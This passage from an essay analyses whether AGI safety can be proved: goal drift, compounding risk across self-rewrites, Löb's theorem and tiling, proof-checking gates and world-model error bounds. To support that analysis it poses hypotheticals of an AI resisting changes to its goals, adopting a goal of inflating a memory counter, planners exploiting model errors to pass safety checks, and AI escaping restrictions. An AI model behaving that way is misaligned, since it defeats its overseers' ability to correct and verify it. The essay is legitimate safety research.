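2. It uses those beliefs to derive the goals that it actively pursues from the goals it started with. The derived goals therefore change with experience too, and may conflict.
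3. A derived goal need not be a logical consequence of the initial goals, and it can come to dominate the system's decisions.
4. Designers can't fully control what the system experiences.
5. So designers can't fix in advance what the system will pursue.

He concluded that an AGI's safety will depend mainly on its education, meaning control of its experience, especially early on, and that even a good education would not guarantee safety. He argued separately that a system with perfectly good goals can still do damage out of ignorance when it meets a new situation. If designers fixed the goals, the knowledge and the resources, they might be able to guarantee safety, but he thought the result would be an ordinary computer with no intelligence.

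Suppose an AGI running the national grid starts with the goal of keeping every customer supplied. After two hard winters, it learns that gas runs short, so it adopts the derived goal of keeping the gas stores full. If this goal is only a means, the AGI will drop it when full stores no longer help anyone. But under Wang's third premise, the AGI could keep hoarding gas even while power stations stand idle and customers have no power. Some people similarly save for retirement all their lives and then can't bear to spend the money.

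Muehlhauser agreed that instrumental goals, the ones an agent pursues as a means to something else, will change with experience, but he thought final goals were different. He quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them.

Yudkowsky had used the same idea against people who said that a powerful AI would rewrite its source code to remove any constraint. Being able to change its goals doesn't give an AI a motive to do so. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, for example, because he currently doesn't want people to die.

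Whether an agent has this motive depends on how it evaluates the future. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that self-modification is harmless exactly when the agent judges possible futures by its current utility function, the function that scores outcomes according to its goal. Suppose the grid AGI could replace its goal with "make the counter in my memory as large as possible". It expects to keep 99% of customers supplied if it leaves its goal alone, and 40% if it makes the change. If it judges both futures by its current goal, it prefers the first and leaves the goal alone. If it were instead designed to score each future by the goal it would have in that future, it would compare 99% success with a counter at its maximum, and make the change. A third design ignores how a rewrite will affect its later behaviour, so it is indifferent between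 the two options and may end up with the new goal by accident.

Wang and Muehlhauser therefore seem to have had different machines in mind. Wang's third premise is true of some designs, but he extends it to every AGI only by defining intelligence in a way that favours his own design. Muehlhauser's reply requires an agent that keeps its final goals separate from the rest of the system and evaluates every rewrite by them, and someone would have to design such an agent deliberately. Wang's point about ignorance is correct, but it counts against outcome claims, since a design claim already allows for a system that has good goals and misjudges a storm.

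The argument for goal preservation also applies to bad goals. If the counter ever became the grid AGI's goal, the AGI would have the same reason to protect the counter that it previously had to protect the customers.

### Parts and wholes

Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, a set of mailing-list posts, used research on complex systems to object to guarantees. When many simple elements interact and adapt, the whole often shows regular patterns that nobody seems able to derive from the rules for the parts. His example was Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid of cells. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These rules produce "gliders", small patterns that travel across the grid, and "guns" that fire gliders for ever. Loosemore was sure that no one would ever find equations that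 take the rules as input and give all such patterns as output.

Loosemore then argued that an AGI would be a system of this kind. It would have to form its own concepts by dealing with the real world, which requires adaptive, interacting parts. In every such system that researchers had studied, the global behaviour differed greatly from the local mechanisms. Designers therefore can't assume that giving the parts tidy rules of inference will make the whole reason tidily. He concluded that "it's a waste of time to look for absolute guarantees", though he granted that the evidence was only strongly suggestive and that his conclusion didn't rule out indications of Friendliness short of a guarantee.

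The Game of Life supports only part of this. Anyone can build a computer out of gliders, so by Turing's theorem no general method can predict everything that happens on the grid. But some facts about the whole grid follow directly from the rules. A cell's next state depends only on itself and its immediate neighbours, so no influence can travel faster than one cell per step, whatever patterns appear. Similarly, nobody can calculate the path of every molecule in a sealed, insulated tank of gas, but its total energy stays the same. For a design claim to be provable, an AGI's goal has to follow directly from the design, as the speed limit follows from the grid's rules, and not depend on which patterns happen to emerge.

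Wilson was betting that designers could arrange this. He wanted to guarantee bounds on the system's goals, accepted any amount of emergence within those bounds, and agreed that predicting much more than the goals would be impossible. He insisted on strong predictability for the goals because he thought that they drift unpredictably unless strongly constrained, and that people who feel confident something will work, without a technical argument for why, are usually wrong.

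Wilson's method was to restrict how components may interact, so that any combination of rational parts would itself be rational. At first he thought these restrictions ruled out any practical design, because they excluded most of the powerful techniques he knew, including genetic algorithms and some kinds of neural network. He later came to believe that acceptable replacements existed, but offered this only as a personal opinion. Twenty years on, the strongest AI systems are large neural networks whose abilities emerge from training, and Loosemore's description fits them much better than Wilson's. Wilson had written that building an AGI through emergence would be a really bad idea, but that people might well manage it with enough brute force or luck.

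### How small errors add up

Wilson told Matt Mahoney, another AGI researcher, that he wanted a proof that the goals would stay in bounds, rather than just good evidence, because rewriting turns small errors into large ones. Mahoney had pointed out that if an AGI builds a better AGI, which then builds a better one, every step in the chain must be free of mistakes. Wilson agreed, and said that any real uncertainty that compounds from one rewrite to the next will soon make a probabilistic theory of safety useless.

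Let pₙ be the chance that the nth rewrite corrupts the goal, given that the goal has survived until then. The chance that it survives N rewrites is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N).

If pₙ is 0.001 every time, each rewrite is 99.9% safe, but the chance that 1,000 rewrites are all safe is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For 10,000 rewrites, the chance is less than one in 20,000.

Now suppose the chance of corruption starts at 0.0005 and halves with each rewrite. The probability that at least one rewrite goes wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances:

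0.0005 + 0.00025 + 0.000125 + … = 0.001.

The total risk stays below 0.001 however long the process goes on. In an intermediate case, the nth rewrite has a 0.001/n chance of losing the goal, so the tenth has a risk of 0.0001. The sum of these chances grows without limit, so the goal will eventually be lost, but the sum grows so slowly that the goal's chance of survival takes about 10³⁰⁰ rewrites to fall to one half.

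| Chance that rewrite n corrupts the goal | Goal survives 1,000 rewrites | Goal survives 1,000,000 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 every time | 0.37 | below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ |
| 0.001 ÷ n | 0.993 | 0.986 |
| 0.0005, then half as much each time | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

So Wilson's conclusion holds if every rewrite brings a new risk of about the same size, and fails if the risk falls quickly enough. A constant risk is also tolerable if it is small enough for the number of rewrites. For a 99% chance of surviving a billion rewrites, the risk per rewrite could be at most about 10⁻¹¹.

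### What would make the error shrink

The risk from each rewrite can fall simply because the rewrites share a possible flaw. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AGI's method of rewriting itself is flawed, in which case each rewrite has a 50% chance of corrupting the goal, and a 90% chance that the method is sound and never corrupts it. The first rewrite then carries a 5% risk. But the total risk over any number of rewrites is at most 10%, and after ten clean rewrites the chance that the method is flawed has dropped to about 0.01%.

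This is a fair objection to Wilson, but it assumes that the tenth rewrite resembles the first. A more capable version may redesign parts that earlier versions left alone, and it may face situations they never met. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that early measurements can be useless for predicting later steps. It describes two systems with the same starting agent, the same initial tests and the same first successor. A later rewrite improves one system further, but no later rewrite changes the other's results. The theorem is about improvement, but the same construction would work for safety, since nothing measured at the start distinguishes the two systems. The theorem assumes that there are no restrictions on what the updates may do.

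Later versions might repair the mistakes of earlier ones. If each rewrite corrupts a sound goal with probability 0.001 and restores a corrupted one with probability 0.1, the goal is corrupt only 0.001/0.101, or about 1%, of the time in the long run. But the repair has to come from outside the corrupted part, for instance from operators who can still reinstall an old version. An AGI whose goal is now a large counter has no reason to restore its concern for customers, and if the flaw affects how it recognises flaws, it won't notice anything wrong. The repair also has to come before the AGI does something irreversible.

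Proofs offer another way to stop the risk from growing. Suppose the AGI adopts a rewrite only with a proof that the new version keeps the goal. All the proofs rely on the same axioms, proof checker and hardware description. If those are correct, no rewrite corrupts the goal, so the total risk is at most the probability that one of these shared assumptions is false, however many rewrites there are. Yudkowsky had this in mind when he spoke of a billion self-modifications without a significant independent chance of failure at each. Random hardware faults are an exception, since each rewrite is another chance for one to occur, but engineers can make them very rare with redundant copies and error-correcting codes.

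Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculated what it costs to shrink the risk without proofs. A gate examines each proposed rewrite and accepts or rejects it. Let δₙ be the chance that it accepts the nth rewrite if that rewrite is unsafe, and tₙ the chance that it accepts it if it is safe. Ideally the δₙ have a finite sum, so that the total risk is bounded, while the tₙ have an infinite sum, so that improvement never stops. Scrivens considers gates that classify rewrites by measured features, in cases where safe and unsafe rewrites can look alike. Under fairly general conditions such a gate obeys

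tₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β,

where C and β are constants and β lies between 0 and 1. If δₙ falls like 1/n², for example, and β is 3/4, then tₙ falls at least as fast as 1/n^1.5, which has a finite sum. The gate ends up rejecting almost everything, and improvement stops. (Some sequences that fall more slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n), escape this theorem.)

Scrivens calculates that with a total δ of 1 across a million rewrites, the best classifier would accept only about 87, even if all of them were safe. A gate that accepts only rewrites it can prove safe has δ = 0 for every rewrite, and would accept 500,000 if it could prove half of them safe.

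The comparison depends a lot on how alike the safe and unsafe rewrites look. The figure of 87 applies when their average scores are one standard deviation apart. At six standard deviations, the same formula lets the classifier accept about 89% of the safe rewrites. Scrivens reports separations below 0.1 in three test systems, so the pessimistic case may well be realistic, but a better way of measuring rewrites would change the result.

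The proposed prover also works only for a narrow range of changes. It accepts a change if the new parameters lie within a set distance of a version already known to be safe, so a thorough redesign would need a different kind of proof. That distance is the safety margin divided by a bound on how quickly behaviour can change. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the prover accepted 35% of the safe changes, but those proofs hold only if an estimate of the bound is correct. Without relying on that estimate, the proof covered changes to at most 17,408 adjustable parameters.

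Other researchers have accepted a weaker guarantee so that the system can keep improving. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will increase its utility. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces each proof with statistical evidence of improvement and divides a fixed allowance of risk among all the rewrites, much as the halving sequence does. The evidence concerns one specified evaluation, so the guarantee doesn't protect the system's goal from corruption that the evaluation fails to detect.

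### Löb's theorem

At first, people would write or check the proofs. An AGI that improves itself quickly would have to take over this work and decide whether to trust a more capable successor. Löb's theorem, discussed earlier, makes this difficult because it limits what a system can prove about its own reliability.

Let T be a consistent formal theory that includes arithmetic. Someone who trusts T believes, for every statement P, that if T proves P, then P is true. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only if T already proves P. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

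The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves □P → P.
2. Add "P is false" to T as a new axiom, and call the larger theory T′. Since T′ proves that P is false, it also proves that □P is false. In other words, T′ proves that T does not prove P.
3. If T does not prove P, then no contradiction can follow from adding "P is false" to T. T′ can carry out this reasoning, so T′ proves that T′ is consistent.
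4. By Gödel's theorem, T′ must then be inconsistent.
5. So "P is false" contradicts T, which means that T proves P.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 what this means for an AI that builds its own successor. Suppose the grid AGI, called A, takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It has designed a faster successor, B, which follows the same rule with the same theory. Under its rule, A must prove that B will take only safe actions before switching B on.

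A can read B's code, so it can prove that if B takes an action b, then T proves "b is safe". To get from there to "b is safe", A needs

□(b is safe) → b is safe

for every action b that B might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for those actions that T already proves safe. A would therefore need a separate safety proof for every action B might ever choose, including responses to storms and breakdowns that A has never thought of. If A could do all that, it would hardly need B.

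The problem is worse for harmful actions. Suppose T proves that opening the hospital's breaker is unsafe. If A could still prove the line above for that action, A could also prove in T that T never proves the action safe, and therefore that T is consistent. But by Gödel's theorem, a consistent T can't prove its own consistency. So A can't even rule out, by reasoning in T, that B will find a "proof" that cutting off the hospital is safe.

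B may still be safe, and an engineer who trusts T can see that it is. Löb's theorem only prevents A from proving it in advance. This limit applies even if B is A itself, unchanged, at a later time.

The obstacle also arises only if B's safety rests on B's own proofs. If all of B's requests go through `set_output`, for example, A can easily prove that B will respect the cap there, because that proof doesn't mention what B believes. If B instead sends A the full proof for each action, A can check it line by line and so prove for itself that the action is safe, without assuming that T is reliable in general. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests something similar, with a second agent that may think but not act, or a machine that may rewrite only certain parts of its source code. These arrangements give up some of the speed and freedom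 that made a successor attractive.

### Weaker successors and other logical remedies

A can avoid the obstacle by giving B a weaker theory. Suppose T₁ is a theory T₀ plus the axiom that everything T₀ proves about safety is true, T₂ is T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An AGI that reasons in T₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉, because T₁₀ includes the axiom that everything T₉ proves about safety is true. That successor can approve one that reasons in T₈. After ten rewrites, the successor reasons in T₀, which has no such axiom, so it can't approve another successor this way.

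*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes this loss of strength as the "Löbian obstacle", since each system can prove the consistency only of a weaker theory than its own. The loss might be bearable in practice, because an AGI could start with T at level one billion and the lower theories would still be strong enough for engineering. But the countdown from that level would have nothing to do with running a grid, and two AGIs at the same level would be unable to approve each other. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions in which an endless line of agents approve their successors and none falls below a chosen level of strength, so the countdown isn't strictly necessary.

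In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) has A try to prove that safety proofs will exist in the future, rather than prove safety directly. (This research is usually called "tiling" because the desired property should repeat from one version to the next, like a pattern of tiles.) A can do that for B, since B acts only when it has a proof. The people who chose T then have to take the final step, from "T proves that it is safe" to "it is safe". This seems reasonable, since they were already relying on T. Payor notes that the idea is not new.

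Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs, because they assume the principle of self-trust that Löb's theorem restricts. It proposes two replacements that avoid the contradiction, but these are still some way from a working system that approves its successors.

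### Trust without certainty

Most systems that act in the real world can't prove that their actions are safe. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* calls logical certainty an illusion, because even an agent that relies on proofs has to start from assumptions about how likely different environments are. An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs might therefore lose little, and Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning.

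Self-reference also causes trouble for systems that reason with probabilities. Let S be the sentence "this system gives S a probability below 0.5", and suppose the system has exact access to its own probabilities. If it gives S less than 0.5, it can deduce that S is true and should give it a probability of 1. If it gives S at least 0.5, it can deduce that S is false and should give it 0. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed in 2013 that a system can avoid the contradiction if it has access to its own probabilities to any desired precision but never exactly. It can then give S a probability of exactly 0.5 without being certain whether that probability is below 0.5, although no computer could run their system.

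Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, could in principle run on a computer. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains it as a market in mathematical sentences. Each sentence has a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability, while a slow process of deduction reveals which sentences are theorems. If sentences such as "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7" were regularly priced at 0.3, a trader could make steady money by selling them, since only about one in ten is true. Prices have to adjust until no easily computed strategy can keep making money like this, so they settle near 0.1. The market also trades in sentences about its own future prices, and in the long run it comes to trust them in much the way that T can't trust its own proofs.

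An agent with such beliefs might still change its goal. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) tries to prove that certain agents have no motive to rewrite themselves. These agents follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation.

Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, meaning its response to every possible observation. For any policy that includes a rewrite, another policy specifies the same outward actions from the start without one. If only outward behaviour affects the outcome, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers the one with the rewrite. The proof is correct, but we learn little from it about trust, as Demski and colleagues admit, because an agent that has planned every future action has no decisions left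 to entrust to its later self.

A harder theorem covers an agent that chooses each action when the time comes and knows in advance only the rule it will use to choose. This is much closer to A's position when it considers B. Two of the theorem's five assumptions are severe. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation, and the agent must estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew what it would choose. Demski and colleagues compare this second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

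The theorem also leaves the agent free to rewrite itself when it is indifferent, because it shows only that the agent does not strictly prefer to do so. And like the argument about the murder pill, the theorem concerns motives, so it offers no protection against a rewrite that the agent wrongly believes to be harmless.

Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. The 2025 theorem treats self-modification as a special class of action whose effects are certain. Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026) describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, in which any action may have some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. Demski calls it an incremental improvement.

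*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* deals with the chess assumption. If the agent's estimate of its future choice is off by at most ε, then a rewrite can appear at most ε better than making no change. If the agent keeps learning and its beliefs meet further conditions, the average of these errors over time tends to zero.

That is real progress, but a guarantee over an unlimited number of rewrites would need a bound on the total error, and an average that tends to zero doesn't provide one. If the error at step n were 1/n, the average over the first N steps would tend to zero while the sum grew without limit. The errors here are in estimates of value, not chances of corruption, but the total would need a bound in either case. One version of the result also requires the agent to explore its environment, which is a problem for a grid controller if some actions it hasn't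 tried cause blackouts.

All of this is still far from the AI systems that people build. Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and say that such theorems have a long way to go before they can give significant practical advice. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from October 2026, lists the tiling research among conditional results for idealised agents. The survey notes that when a system revises the mechanism that selects its successors, any guarantee about the old mechanism needs checking again. It was still an open question how safety requirements hold up over long sequences of such revisions in systems built on language models.

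*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) argues that self-improvement is much less likely than most accounts of AI risk assume. Löb's theorem gives this claim some support, since an AGI that cares about its goal has a reason not to build a successor if it can't establish that the successor will share that goal. But the AGI's developers may build the successor themselves, and a less careful AGI might build one anyway.

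Designers could also keep part of the system from being rewritten. A reader of *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's call for help with the tiling research, preferred to assume a learning algorithm with a fixed top level that is still general enough for the AI to become very powerful. The grid AGI could then learn new forecasts, strategies and derived goals, while the part that compares options by how well they keep customers supplied stayed as its designers wrote it. The AGI would never have to approve a new version of that part, so Löb's theorem would not be an obstacle. The designers would still have to prove that what the AGI learns can't bypass the fixed part, and that "keep customers supplied" still refers to actual customers as the AGI's picture of the world changes.

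## Whether harm and the world can be described well enough for a proof

A goal such as "keep customers supplied" concerns people and houses outside the computer, as does nearly everything people fear from an AGI. A theorem about harm therefore needs mathematical descriptions of both the harm and the world in which it might happen. Advocates think people can write these descriptions well enough for the systems that matter most. Critics think they cannot, and that even a correct proof would therefore not show that a system is safe.

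### A checkpoint between the AI and the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs that put a checkpoint between an AI and the world. The AI can be built in any way, and may be a neural network that nobody understands. The checkpoint needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns the possible next states with their probabilities. If nobody knows the right probabilities, it returns a set of candidates. The specification ψ takes this model and the AI's policy π, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and assigns them a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a blackout. The verifier calculates that number or a bound on it. The AI may act only if the result lies in a permitted range, for example

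ψ(π, m) < 1/1,000,000.

On the national grid, one night could go like this:

1. Engineers, probably with help from other AI systems, write a model of the lines, power stations, weather and demand.
2. The operators and a regulator agree that the probability of any line overloading before morning must be below one in a million.
3. The AGI proposes a plan for the night together with a proof certificate that a small program can check.
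4. If the certificate is valid, the plan goes ahead. If not, the old control system stays in charge.
5. During the night, a monitor compares meter readings with the model's predictions. If they drift apart, a simpler backup controller takes over.

The AGI could have a terrible goal and still be unable to get a false proof past the checker.

Dalrymple and colleagues had good reasons to state the guarantee as a numerical bound on risk. Storms and equipment failures are partly random, so no plan that supplies electricity can truthfully promise that no line will ever overload, but a bound on the probability can be true. The bound can also account for doubts about the model. Finally, the public can debate a number. A regulator, for example, can ask why one in a million is acceptable and whether the assumptions behind it are right.

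"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read, and calls for at least level 8 for a strong guarantee. Its definition is looser, because it also admits an estimate that is certain to converge on the right bound if the computer runs for long enough. Such an estimate is little help to an operator who has to decide soon.

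### A certificate for a reservoir

A small example shows what a certificate can look like. A city gets its power from a reservoir so large that it never fills up. In the model, the water rises by one unit each day with probability 0.9 and falls by one unit with probability 0.1. The water is now at seven units, and the city loses power if the water reaches zero.

Give a water level of s units the score (1/9)ˢ. The average score tomorrow is then

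0.1 × (1/9)ˢ⁻¹ + 0.9 × (1/9)ˢ⁺¹ = (1/9)ˢ × (0.9 + 0.1) = (1/9)ˢ.

So the score stays the same on average until the reservoir is empty. An empty reservoir has a score of 1 and no level has a negative score, so the chance that the reservoir ever runs dry is at most today's score, (1/9)⁷, or about one in 4.8 million. The score is the certificate, and a checker only has to confirm one line of algebra to establish this bound for every future day, without simulating any of them.

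If the water actually falls on one day in five, the chance of running dry is (1/4)⁷, or one in 16,384. That is nearly 300 times the proved figure, although the algebra was correct.

Engineers who aren't sure of the probability can use a more cautious model, in which the chance of a fall can be anything up to 0.2 and can change from day to day. The score (1/4)ˢ never rises on average under any of these possibilities, so the bound of one in 16,384 holds for all of them. To get the bound below one in a million, they would have to start with ten units of water, instead of the seven that were enough under the first model.

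Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the same approach for human behaviour because they doubt anyone can write a model of people that is both readable and highly accurate. The model would list everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier would have to account for every action on the list.

### Machines that refuse unproved code

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had already proposed building proof checking into the equipment that an AGI would have to use. Both also helped write the 2024 paper. Like CSER, they set the halting problem aside, because engineers need proofs only about particular systems and can design those systems to make the proofs possible.

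In Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, each program would come with a proof that running it meets a specification, a combination known as proof-carrying code. Chips would run a program only after checking its proof. A drone or a DNA synthesiser would contain secure hardware that checks each action against fixed rules, an arrangement they call a provable contract. Other contracts would control how anyone may change those rules, for instance by a vote. People would write the specifications with AI's help, and AI would write the code and the proofs but never the proof checker. A checker can be very short, and one for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python.

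The two proposals overlap a lot, but they differ in how much of the world they need to describe. Tegmark and Omohundro mostly describe locks on devices, and many of their specifications, such as "nobody can log in without valid credentials", need only a modest description of the surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues want to verify an output's consequences, which always requires a world model.

More controversially, Tegmark and Omohundro expect the finished AGI to be ordinary code rather than a neural network. Developers would train networks to discover useful algorithms, then use other AI tools to turn what the networks had learned into code. They argue that networks are special because they can learn, and have no particular advantage once learning is over. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library and likes formal verification, rejects this in the talk *Formal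 Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds doesn't expect ordinary code to beat machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people would still have to deal with the risks from networks. The checkpoint design avoids this dispute because it requires a proof about the network's plan rather than its billions of parameters.

Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AGI. They argue that computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough adversary may find it. This is right for a completely specified machine, but the proof may be an exhaustive check that nobody could finish. A system may therefore be safe even if nobody has found a proof. The argument also doesn't help with claims about people, because nobody has a complete specification of a person.

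The locks also have to be everywhere. Hatfield-Dodds points out that a "tool" that only answers questions becomes an agent as soon as someone puts it in a loop that asks for the best next action and carries out the answer. In response, Omohundro proposes restricting powerful AI to formal problems, requiring it to return proofs with its solutions, and securing the infrastructure against any AI that escapes the restriction. Omohundro has since worried that models small enough to run on a phone may be able to do harm, which would make this harder than if dangerous AI needed enormous data centres.

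### Whether science is complete enough

Andrew Dickson objected that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules, so nobody can derive a proof about the physical world from them. Omohundro replied that the basic laws are known for all ordinary conditions. The Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together seem to account for everything outside extremes such as black holes and the early universe, and each branch of engineering has its own tested models and design rules.

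This is a good answer to the claim that the laws are missing, but a proof also requires calculating with them. In 2024, simulating a single oxygen nucleus from its quarks was far beyond any supercomputer. Physicists use a series of approximations to get from quarks to how water freezes, and they choose many of these partly because they already know how water behaves. The resulting models can be excellent, but their accuracy depends on experiments.

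Dickson's complaint about missing data is harder to answer. A proof that a drug won't harm a particular patient would need facts about that patient's cells that can't be derived from the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't determine whether a molecule is toxic without further information about the human body. They would infer the missing facts from observations and allow for the remaining uncertainty.

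Nora Ammann, one of their co-authors, defended the project by distinguishing accuracy from exactness. A model might predict that a transformer stays below 50 degrees without giving the exact temperature. If the prediction is true, it is enough to prove that a part rated for 60 degrees won't overheat. The cautious reservoir model works the same way. Such models are called sound over-approximations, because they include everything that can happen and usually much that can't.

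The approach depends on finding over-approximations that are both true and informative. A model in which the reservoir may fall on any day with any probability is sound, but it gives no useful bound on the risk of a blackout. Engineers can do much better than that for transformers and reservoirs, but for a human mind they may have to allow nearly every reaction to nearly every message, and they could prove very little from such a model. Hatfield-Dodds considers it absurd to claim that useful bounds are feasible in such open-ended settings, and would want to see a working demonstration. Ammann's reply makes the approach credible for equipment, but she hasn't shown how to model a person.

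### The DNA synthesiser

The argument was most specific about DNA synthesisers, machines that make DNA to order. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, had described a scenario in which terrorists use an AGI to design a virus. To stop such an attack, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed design software that would produce only what was "provably safe for humans" and a synthesiser that would operate only with a proof of safety.

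Hatfield-Dodds said that proving a new genetic sequence harmless would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and the proof would have to cover everything the sequence could do there. It would also involve quantum chemistry calculations on a scale that nobody can come close to.

Omohundro later answered that they had meant for a biosafety board, not the machine, to decide which sequences are safe. The board would list the permitted sequences, and the synthesiser would have to be provably unable to make any others. This is far easier to prove, because the world model only has to cover the synthesiser and the specification only has to compare one string of letters with another. Engineers would still have the hard task of showing that nobody can get around the check by tampering with the machine.

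The answer keeps the proposal workable by narrowing its scope. There are about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of only 100 letters, so almost any new sequence will be off the list, and a researcher who needs one will have to ask the board, which will judge it by ordinary scientific evidence. The theorem also doesn't cover what customers do with permitted sequences after delivery, such as joining several together.

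It is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 paper. One of its examples is an AI that could verify whether a given sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a set bound, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Dalrymple and colleagues describe some of their examples as ambitious and not yet realised, and this must be one of them. Hatfield-Dodds's objection fully applies to it.

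### Moving the problem into the model

More generally, Hatfield-Dodds complains that a world model moves the problem of safety rather than solving it. Someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and at that point it might be better to list the threats directly and ask why each would or wouldn't be serious.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this. They argue that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is fair, since grid operators who rely on tests also assume something about storms and may never have written it down. If the proof is valid, any failure must come from the model, the specification or the checking equipment, so people know where to look.

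But being explicit takes time. A team that spends two years modeling the grid may have less time to notice that the backup generators share a fuel supplier. A proof is worth that effort if people are likely to make mistakes in reasoning from the assumptions to the conclusion. This is often true of a complicated program, where overlooking one case in a million can be fatal. A proof is less clearly worth the effort for a plan to influence a national election, where most of the uncertainty is in the assumptions.

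They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then an accurate enough world model must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks because an attack can require much less knowledge than a proof of safety. An attacker can black out a city by understanding one vulnerable substation, but defenders need a model that covers all of them to prove that nobody can do it. An AI's knowledge may also be spread across its parameters in a form that no one can inspect, in which case its success wouldn't give people a model they could audit.

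Even in software, whether a program causes harm can depend on systems outside it. For example, a program might send ordinary queries to a database on another company's server. Each query is harmless by itself, but a certain sequence triggers an unknown bug and destroys the data. To rule this out, a proof would need a model that includes the other company's code and its bug. *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs* (Saxe, 2026) argues that this problem applies to modern software generally, because programs belong to systems that span organisations that don't share their code, so any complete verification has to rest on dangerous simplifications. The program's owner can still prove that it never sends more than ten queries a minute, or that it never sends any, but the difficulty arises when the requirement is that it do no damage anywhere.

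### How model error weakens a bound

How accurate a world model has to be depends on how long the system runs. Let d be the proved bound on the probability of harm in the model, and let T be the number of steps. Assume that at every step, whatever the state and the action, the model's probability for any event is within e of the true one. (In mathematical terms, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most e.)

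One can then imagine the model and the world running side by side, with their random events matched as closely as possible. At each step they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − e. The chance that they part at some point in T steps is at most Te. If harm occurs in the world, then either it also occurs in the model or the two have parted, so

P(harm in the world) ≤ d + Te.

Suppose the proof gives a risk of one in a million, so d = 0.000001. Let the model be off by at most e = 0.00001 per step, which would be superb for a model of anything complicated, and let T = 10,000. Then

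0.000001 + 10,000 × 0.00001 = 0.100001.

The guaranteed upper limit on the probability of failure has risen from one in a million to about one in ten, which takes a week if each step lasts a minute. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula for a proof that rules out all risk in the model. The specification then holds in the world with probability at least (1 − e)ᵀ, which is about 0.905 with these figures.

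To keep the week's total below two in a million, e would have to be at most 10⁻¹⁰. At one step a minute, a grid would take 19,000 years to record 10¹⁰ steps, so operating records alone could hardly show that e is that small. The engineers would need a well-tested theory of the equipment.

The bound is a worst case because it treats every departure from the model as a disaster. Perhaps only one departure in a thousand would overload a line, which would make the real risk about one in 10,000. But the guarantee can't include that one-in-a-thousand figure until somebody justifies it.

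Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving the AI for a limited time and then verifying it again. With T = 100, the bound drops to about 0.001. But the week contains a hundred such periods, and their bounds add up to about 0.1 again. Shorter periods help only if something changes between them, for example if the operators use the latest readings to correct the model.

Putting the uncertainty inside the model helps more. If the true chance of a falling water level is always below 0.2, the cautious reservoir model covers it, and no error term is needed for it. But the model leaves out a landslide that empties the reservoir overnight, so the error term e has to include the probability of one.

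A good record in ordinary conditions isn't enough either, because e has to hold for whatever the AGI does. A planner that searches a million plans for the one that passes the check and uses the fewest resources will tend to find plans that look good because the model is wrong about them. So the same model becomes less trustworthy as the planner gets more powerful. Tegmark and Omohundro list a version of this problem among their open challenges, which is how to bound the errors in a computational model of physical hardware and turn those error bounds into practical bounds on the hardware's behaviour.

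A proof guarantees safety only if its model of the world is right, so monitoring the system while it runs is still useful for detecting errors in the model, even though Hatfield-Dodds remarked that it would be pointless if the designers really had a guarantee. Monitoring can reveal that a demand forecast is slowly drifting away from the readings, but it won't help much if the first sign of error is a blackout.

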